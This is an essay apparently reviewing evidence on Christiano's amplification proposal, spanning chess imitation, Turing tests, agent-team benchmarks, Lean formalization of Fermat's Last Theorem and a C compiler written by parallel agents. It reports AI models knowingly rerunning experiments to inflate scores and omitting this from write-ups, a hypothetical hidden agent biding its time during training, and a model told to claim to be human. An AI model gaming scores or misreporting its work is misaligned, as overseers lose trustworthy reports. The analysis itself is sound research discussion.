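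They also consider a hidden agent that lets the model imitate people faithfully during training while it waits for a chance to act. Until then, the agent only approves whatever the imitating part produces. They point out that this takes no computation, so training should put that part of the network to better use.

This is a good reason to doubt that such an agent would develop. It is less reassuring about an agent that already exists and diverts only a millionth of the probability, because that agent loses so little accuracy that training would hardly discourage it. The disagreement is then about whether learning to imitate people produces independent aims. Yudkowsky expects this of any sufficiently powerful learner, but Cohen and Hutter think the known arguments for it fail.

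### Chess programs that copy people

In chess, researchers can compare the two tasks directly. A computer beat the world champion in 1997. The first version of Maia, a model trained to predict what people will play, came 23 years later. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that Maia matched just over half of human moves at best, and predicted even blunders better than strong chess engines did. The delay fits Yudkowsky's claim, although researchers had also put far more effort into winning than into copying people.

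The newest results support part of his argument. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) uses a recent version of Maia to generate 16 moves that a player of a given strength might make. Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any person, evaluates them, and a small network predicts the player's choice from Maia's output and Stockfish's evaluations. For players rated above 3000 in fast online games, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%. Most of the gain disappeared when Carlson trained the system on the same data without Stockfish's evaluations. The evaluations helped most when Maia's first choice was a tactical mistake that the player avoided. A program apparently needs a good deal of the best players' ability to calculate in order to imitate them.

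Predictions for players rated between 2500 and 2800 hardly improved. Carlson supplied Stockfish's evaluations for only a small part of those games, so this doesn't show that calculation matters less at that level. He also had to remove many accounts, because between 76% and 98% of the data above a rating of 3000 came from bots or from accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. A model trained on all of it would largely have learned to imitate engines.

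Carlson used the version of Maia introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). The paper's largest model predicted 57.1% of moves in a test of 884,049 positions from ordinary players' games, compared with 55.9% for the previous best system. A version one-sixteenth of the size predicted 55.4%. The previous best system searched ahead, but the new models don't, so a program can predict ordinary players' moves this well without anything like an engine's calculation. When Monroe and colleagues trained a network of the same design on an engine's games instead, it helped the engine Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

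These percentages don't measure the distance to exact imitation. If a player in some position chooses one move 60% of the time and another 40%, even a perfect model can predict the choice only 60% of the time. A perfect copy of the player, choosing in the same proportions, would match the player's move just 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from this kind of inconsistency.

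Copying a particular person is harder than copying a typical player of the same strength. According to Carlson, earlier researchers improved predictions by four to five percentage points by retraining Maia on one player's games, but they needed at least 5,000 games. His own system describes each player's style with 32 numbers, which added only 0.2 points for the top players. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) starts by finding known players who resemble a new player, and notes that this is much easier than predicting the new player's moves. Monroe and colleagues cite research showing that a program can reliably identify players from a few of their games. Such a program might therefore detect an imitation that fools people.

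The same change can also make an imitation more accurate by one measure and less accurate by another. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) describes models of 16 world champions. Letting the models search ahead made them worse at predicting individual moves but brought their overall pattern of play closer to each champion's.

All of these programs imitate at the lowest grade, which is statistical closeness on average. They show that a program can get this close to an ordinary player without superhuman ability, and that help from a superhuman engine is useful when the player is exceptional.

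### Passing as a person in conversation

Language models have reached the next grade in some settings. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026) had 36 Finns put written questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 without knowing which was which. The judges could ask whatever they liked, and sessions lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges identified the person, 16 mistook the model for the person, and three were undecided. With so few judges, the test could have missed a moderate ability to tell the person from the model. The researchers had also told the model how long each human answer was, which removed one possible clue.

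Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. They relied on it in 23 rounds and were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. The model evidently used colloquial language more noticeably than the people did, so the judges had spotted a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

In the best-known result, a model also fooled people without being indistinguishable from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people talked to a person and a model for five minutes and then decided which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was playing a humanlike character, and LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. An exact imitator would be chosen 50% of the time, whereas anyone who reversed the judges' decisions about GPT-4.5 would have correctly identified it as the model 73% of the time.

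Models have also passed in 15-minute conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. They do worse in some other formats. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people told AI agents from humans with 72% accuracy, perhaps because the agents' messages were more than three times as long as people's. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken conversation, human judges were 73% accurate. Nine AI models acting as judges averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%, so developers couldn't yet have relied on those models to do the checking.

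GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test without being smarter than everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky thought a model would need to be that smart to pass a much more demanding test, in which judges could look for every ability a person can show in the time allowed. No five-minute chat is nearly that demanding, and none of these tests required a model to do a day's difficult work as a particular person would.

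We also learn very little from them about hidden properties. In the Finnish test, the model had written its own instructions, including one to say it was human if asked. A judge who found it convincing learned nothing about its honesty, let alone whether it would hide a transmitter in a program.

### Which versions of the proposal need an exact copy?

If people trust a group of imitators only because each one copies a decent person, the copies must be exact or differ only in ways known to be harmless. No chess model or chatbot described here comes near this standard. A behavioural test could not show that a model meets it, because a dishonest model can behave well whenever it is likely to be tested. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong against a group trusted on this basis, even if an exact imitator wouldn't have to be more intelligent than the person it imitates.

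Developers could try to make the imitation exact by giving each member a very narrow task. A model that applies one rule to one position in the Towers of Hanoi has a single right answer, which a program can check. But members with such narrow tasks are close to the clerks in Yudkowsky's Chinese Room Bureaucracy, whose good intentions don't influence what the whole group does.

Christiano's own version doesn't require exact imitation. It needs imitators that have no harmful aims but are competent enough for a group of them to outperform any single member, and overseers who can tell when an imitator has gone wrong. The Turing tests and chess results don't show whether this is possible, because they measure only outward behaviour.

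Exact imitation hardly matters to the separate question of whether many short-lived workers can reason deeply. The copy who adds up fuel, insurance and tax for Hugh has to get the total right, but doesn't have to get it the way Hugh would. Developers can therefore test the idea with any capable language model, though a successful team of such models would not inherit a decent person's intentions.

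## What teams of language models have achieved since

The members of today's agent teams differ from Hugh's imitators in several ways. They already know calculus and much graduate mathematics. Developers first train them to predict human writing, then use reinforcement learning to reward right answers, even when no person would have reached them that way. One context can hold a whole novel, and agents can share files, so a team's records outlast any member.

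Agent teams can therefore test only some of the objections. They can't show whether people who know only algebra could work their way up to a new training method, because no agent starts out knowing so little. They also can't show whether a copy keeps a decent person's intentions. But they can test whether a team without a continuous memory can keep to one goal, stop errors from piling up, and combine more ideas than any member can consider at once. An agent's context fills up, and a new agent has only the files to go on, so a team faces all of these problems on a project much larger than one context.

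### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six types of task. It tested nine models, the strongest being GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The single agents and the teams had the same tools and the same total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt.

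In the simplest team, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without a vote. In another, a coordinator divided the task and checked the results over several rounds. In the third, agents debated as equals, and in the fourth, a coordinator led agents who could also message one another. The table gives average success rates for three of the five arrangements.

| Task | Single agent | Separate agents | Team with a coordinator |
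|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Routine office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Working from a command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Debate did slightly better than a single agent on web research (35%) and office work (66%). Across all tasks and all four kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but individual results ranged from an 81% gain to a 70% loss.

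The financial questions divide naturally among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' official filings and a third works out the effect on their operations. Making a wall in Minecraft doesn't divide like this. A single agent takes three turns to look up the recipe, put six blocks in place and craft the wall. A coordinator's team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and another do the crafting, although the recipe is quick to look up and every agent can see the inventory. Teams with a coordinator averaged about 28 turns per attempt, compared with seven for a single agent, so on an equal budget each of the team's turns got roughly a quarter of the thinking.

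Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This fits the data processing argument, since a capable agent that can see everything gains little from other agents' messages. But the rule is based on only six types of task, and debate's small gain on office work is an exception.

They also report that separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while a team with a coordinator amplified them by a factor of only 4.4. These figures estimate how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not how many more answers were wrong. Across the financial, web, office and Minecraft tasks, single agents failed 53% of the time, separate agents 63%, and teams with a coordinator 54%. A coordinator that checked the work kept nearly all the additional errors out of the final answers, at least in the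 study's teams, which had no more than nine agents.

### When a team should beat its best member

In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) work out mathematically when a team can beat its best member on the same budget. In their main model, agents answer a yes-or-no question slightly better than chance. The agents are arranged in a tree, and at each level small groups vote and send their majority answers up to the next level.

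Suppose groups of three vote, and each member is right 52% of the time, two percentage points better than chance. The majority is then right 3 × 0.52² − 2 × 0.52³ = 53% of the time, which raises the margin over chance to three points. If the majority answers are themselves put to a vote in groups of three, and so on, each further level multiplies a small margin by about 1.5 again. But if one message in five arrives reversed, the answers that reach the first vote are right only 51.2% of the time, and the majority is right 51.8% of the time. The margin is now smaller than the original two points, and it shrinks further with each level, so accuracy falls toward 50%. With groups of three, this happens whenever more than one message in six is reversed.

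A tree with N members at the bottom has log₃ N levels. If each level multiplies the margin by 1.5, the whole tree multiplies it by Nˢ, where s = log 1.5 / log 3, or about 0.37. The same amount of computation could instead let one agent think for longer. In the model, x times as much thinking multiplies that agent's margin by xᵝ. Liu and colleagues prove that while margins are small, a team can beat the single agent with equal computation exactly when s is greater than β.

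With 81 times the original budget, and if messages use none of it, the tree in this example is right 60% of the time. A single agent with the same budget is right 68% of the time if β is 0.5 and 56% of the time if β is 0.25, so the tree does better only in the second case. Shared mistakes can remove that advantage. If a common habit of thought makes all three members of a group give the same answer half the time, each level multiplies the margin by only 1.25, and the tree is right 55% of the time, less often than the single agent at either value of β.

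In the model, a tree is also useful because each agent can read only a limited amount. An agent with room for 200,000 tokens can read only 200 reports of 1,000 tokens each. If one agent could read everything, every other agent should report directly to it, because each extra level can garble the messages. Liu and colleagues tested their theory only in simulations. They also treat agents as voting on one question, though they suggest that a vote can represent whatever a report on a subtask contributes to the answer.

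Equal-budget tests measure efficiency, so they bear on Christiano's fear that even a tenfold slowdown would doom his approach, but they don't show how far an unlimited group could get. An agent that beats a team when both have 4,800 tokens may not keep improving with a million times as many, because its context fills up. Testing what a large team can do requires a project too big for any single context.

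### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026, Anthropic gave dozens of Claude agents the task of formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalizing it means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Human proofs leave out steps that readers can fill in, and the formal version has to include them. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years.

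In the first attempts, the agents had some early success but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Only about 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from those attempts. Anthropic then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that one of its researchers, Tianyi Peng, had designed with colleagues at Columbia University.

Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements. Each card holds one statement and links to the others that its proof uses. DAPLab (2026), Peng's group at Columbia, describes this as a single tree that people and agents can work on in parallel. The agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. Because Prove2Me stores statements and proofs in separate files, an agent can use a theorem without reading its proof. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for results to reuse.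 A newcomer can therefore start from one card and the statements the card depends on, without reading everything its predecessors tried.

The successful run took 11 days. The final proof contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of the main public library of Lean mathematics. The agents generated about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem.

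Small risks of error would normally add up over that many theorems. But Lean rejects any incorrect proof and the agent can try again, so a mistake only causes delay. This check is stronger than the voting in MAKER because it still works when every agent makes the same mistake.

Lean can't determine whether an unproved statement is true or worth proving. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. On the second day, for example, an agent reviewed a list of the points with rational coordinates on the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15. It confirmed that (5, 9) is on the curve, since both sides equal 90 there, and relied on known results for the claim that the list was complete. This subtask was self-contained because an agent could check the list without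 knowing how the curve related to Fermat's Last Theorem.

Some agents also looked beyond their own cards. On the fourth day, one of them questioned a colleague's estimate that a lemma would take a few days, because the suggested proof depended on a theorem of Kenneth Ribet's for which the project's plan allowed months. It then found a shortcut that worked for the type of curve in the main argument, but not for the lemma as written. A worker who sees only her own contract would have had no reason to look for it. The agents revised their shared plan as they went. On the morning of the fifth day, the plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument by the mathematician Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening.

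About five hours later, after a remark from a human reviewer, one agent read back through the statements to work out which of Mazur's arguments the team had used. It concluded that they had followed a proof from 1977, not the better-known one from 1978. So the team had completed a deep part of the proof before at least one of its agents could describe the route. Unlike the clerks in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, though, this agent could find out by reading the statements.

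During the run, people only stated the goal in one line and occasionally commented on priorities. But the agents followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, and adapted 106 files from earlier formalization projects. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports the view of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the theorem. He thinks we can learn a great deal from the achievement about what formalization can now do, but nothing about mathematics.

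### A longer proof, with more direction

A few weeks later, another company's agents formalized an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents did this in 24 days. Groups are collections of transformations, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of every finite group. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The agents' version has about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

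Here, mathematicians and engineers directed the agents. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, the project had 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. The agents found 34 major discrepancies in the published arguments. One was in a 1986 proof by a mathematician named Walter, where a crucial step fails for the group PSL₂(49).

To fill this gap, the project worked with the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem, drawing on theory that Solomon had developed in 1976. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) reports that the agents helped construct the theorem. The team therefore did more than translate. But it knew exactly which statement it had to rescue, and it had help from two experts on the classification.

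Other formalization projects gave agents more freedom. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta describes how Axiom formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry of about 7,654 pages. Axiom imposed only a loose hierarchy, and the agents found their own tasks to do in parallel. At first, one of the company's Lean experts had to teach them good taste. Scientific American reports that the company Math, Inc. gave its system only the original paper for a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and the system wrote about 120,000 lines of Lean. Math, Inc. also said that in many areas of mathematics, Lean still lacks the basic results that a formalization would need.

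### A relay that wrote a compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports an experiment at Anthropic that more closely resembles Ought's relay of programmers. Sixteen agents running on Opus 4.6, with none in charge, wrote a compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions a computer can run. Each session began with an empty context, so the agent had to learn the state of the project from the shared code and its predecessors' notes. It claimed a task by writing a small file, did the work and merged the result with the others' changes, and then a new session began.

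Ought's players solved four puzzles in 288 turns of ten minutes. Carlini's agents wrote a working compiler of 100,000 lines in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, for just under $20,000. It could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. An agent wrote about 70,000 tokens per session on average, so it had far more time to understand the state of the work than a person with ten minutes. The agents also had a large set of tests that showed them what still needed fixing, which the players mostly lacked.

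Carlini put most of his effort into those tests. As long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. But the agents got stuck compiling the core of Linux, because it was a single enormous task. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, a compiler that already worked. A new test compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If Linux ran, the fault wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it didn't, the agents could narrow down which of those files were responsible. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files. Some pairs of files failed together although each worked on its own, so the agents also had to test combinations.

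This was the project's most important division of labour, and it came from a person who could see why the whole team was stuck. Despite the tests, the agents also reached a limit. Towards the end, new features frequently broke old ones, and the agents never got their compiler to produce small enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it used GCC for that stage.

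These three projects had a good deal in common.

| Project | What the agents could follow | What people contributed | How the agents could check their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A published account of the proof | The goal, the platform and occasional priorities | Lean |
| Finite simple groups | About 15,000 pages of published proofs | Continuous direction, and help with a gap | Lean |
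| C compiler | A short specification and a well-understood language | Tests, and a way to divide up the hardest task | Tests and comparison with GCC |

In each case, the team had a known goal and a program could check which parts were finished. This makes it much easier to decide who deserves credit, which Wentworth considers a central problem for large groups. It also lets an agent build on another agent's theorem without asking how reliable that agent is. The results are strong evidence that many agents can build something far too large for any one context, but weaker evidence that a group can find something new on its own.

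### Research without an answer to follow

Yudkowsky's challenge was to invent a training method, and Epoch AI, a research group, has set today's models almost exactly that task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, and no internet access, to find a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

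Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, and it seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as fishing for better results. Their reasoning shows they knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up.

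The models had trouble with known ideas as well as new ones. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still fell short of its results. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Models can therefore miss a known target even when a program can measure their progress towards it. Unlike a failed proof in Lean, a failed experiment may mean that the idea is bad, that the code has a bug, or that the run was unlucky.

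Agents had even more trouble when they had to judge their own progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for language models, and extra money for experiments. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both, scoring them two and one out of six.

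The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, decided the ideas didn't work, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They stopped with more than half their model budget unspent.

These agents also had reviewers, because the researchers told them to send drafts to another agent and to outside reviewing tools, which raised many of the problems that the human authors later did. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing their approach. Noticing a problem isn't enough if nobody can think of a better plan. In the sepsis task, by contrast, a safety lead found that the program missed patients and had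 a fairly clear idea of what to change.

The experiment covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment for one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Neither this study nor Epoch AI's compared a team with a single agent, so the failures aren't evidence that dividing up research makes it worse. But a team would need the judgement that these agents lacked, either in one member or from several members combined.

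Agents do better at research when every attempt gets a score. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Kirgis and colleagues list this among the tasks on which agents have beaten people, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones. The agents were searching for whatever scored highest, which is how Yudkowsky feared a group that lacked understanding would have to invent things.

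### One model that thinks for longer

Christiano's proposal relies on dividing a question among many copies, but one copy can also learn to think for longer through reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, writing out its reasoning each time. A program scores the answers, and training makes the reasoning behind the right ones more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the steps, so the model can learn ways of thinking that no person has shown it. It can also refer back to its failed guesses and half-formed ideas while it works, as a single long-lived reasoner would.

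Results on a puzzle test called ARC show how much this continuity can matter. The official software deleted a model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed its older actions too. *Evaluations and Measurement* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when researchers kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. The model also wrote only a sixth as much. Under the official rules, it had been like a player in Ought's relay, who could see what the previous player had done but not always why.

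The same result makes the contrast with a relay less sharp. Once a model condenses its old reasoning, it works from its own notes. A single agent on a project the size of the Fermat proof would have to condense its reasoning repeatedly, guessing each time what it might need later.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes an evaluation of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more parallel attempts reliably improved results. Longer reasoning stopped helping as the context filled up. Extra attempts often didn't help because the agents couldn't tell which ones had succeeded.

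This route has another drawback for Christiano, because it rewards models for a measurable result, which he hoped imitation would let developers avoid. The models that knowingly inflated their scores in Epoch AI's test are an example of what worried him. The agents in the Fermat and compiler projects also ran on models trained this way, so their success doesn't show that a group of pure imitators would have done as well.

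AI systems also produced new mathematics in 2026, and some of this work combined both routes. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how AxiomProver, the tool behind the finite groups project, works on open problems. Researchers give it a problem in ordinary language, which it translates into Lean. It then works without them for about 24 hours, while a separate checker examines every step. By May, five leading journals had accepted articles based on its proofs. Anthropic finds that Claude often writes partial proofs in Lean while working on a new result, apparently to test whether its approach is working.

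In October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This solved the first half of a famous problem about the theory. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked that the proof's million lines of Lean addressed the right problem. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. People can therefore rely on a deep result whose proof they can't follow, if they understand the question and trust the proof checker. Whether this result counts for or against the tree depends on how OpenAI organised the work.

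The proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Those ten would be copies of one able person, much like the civilisation of Christianos that Yudkowsky was prepared to trust, and each would have had years to think.
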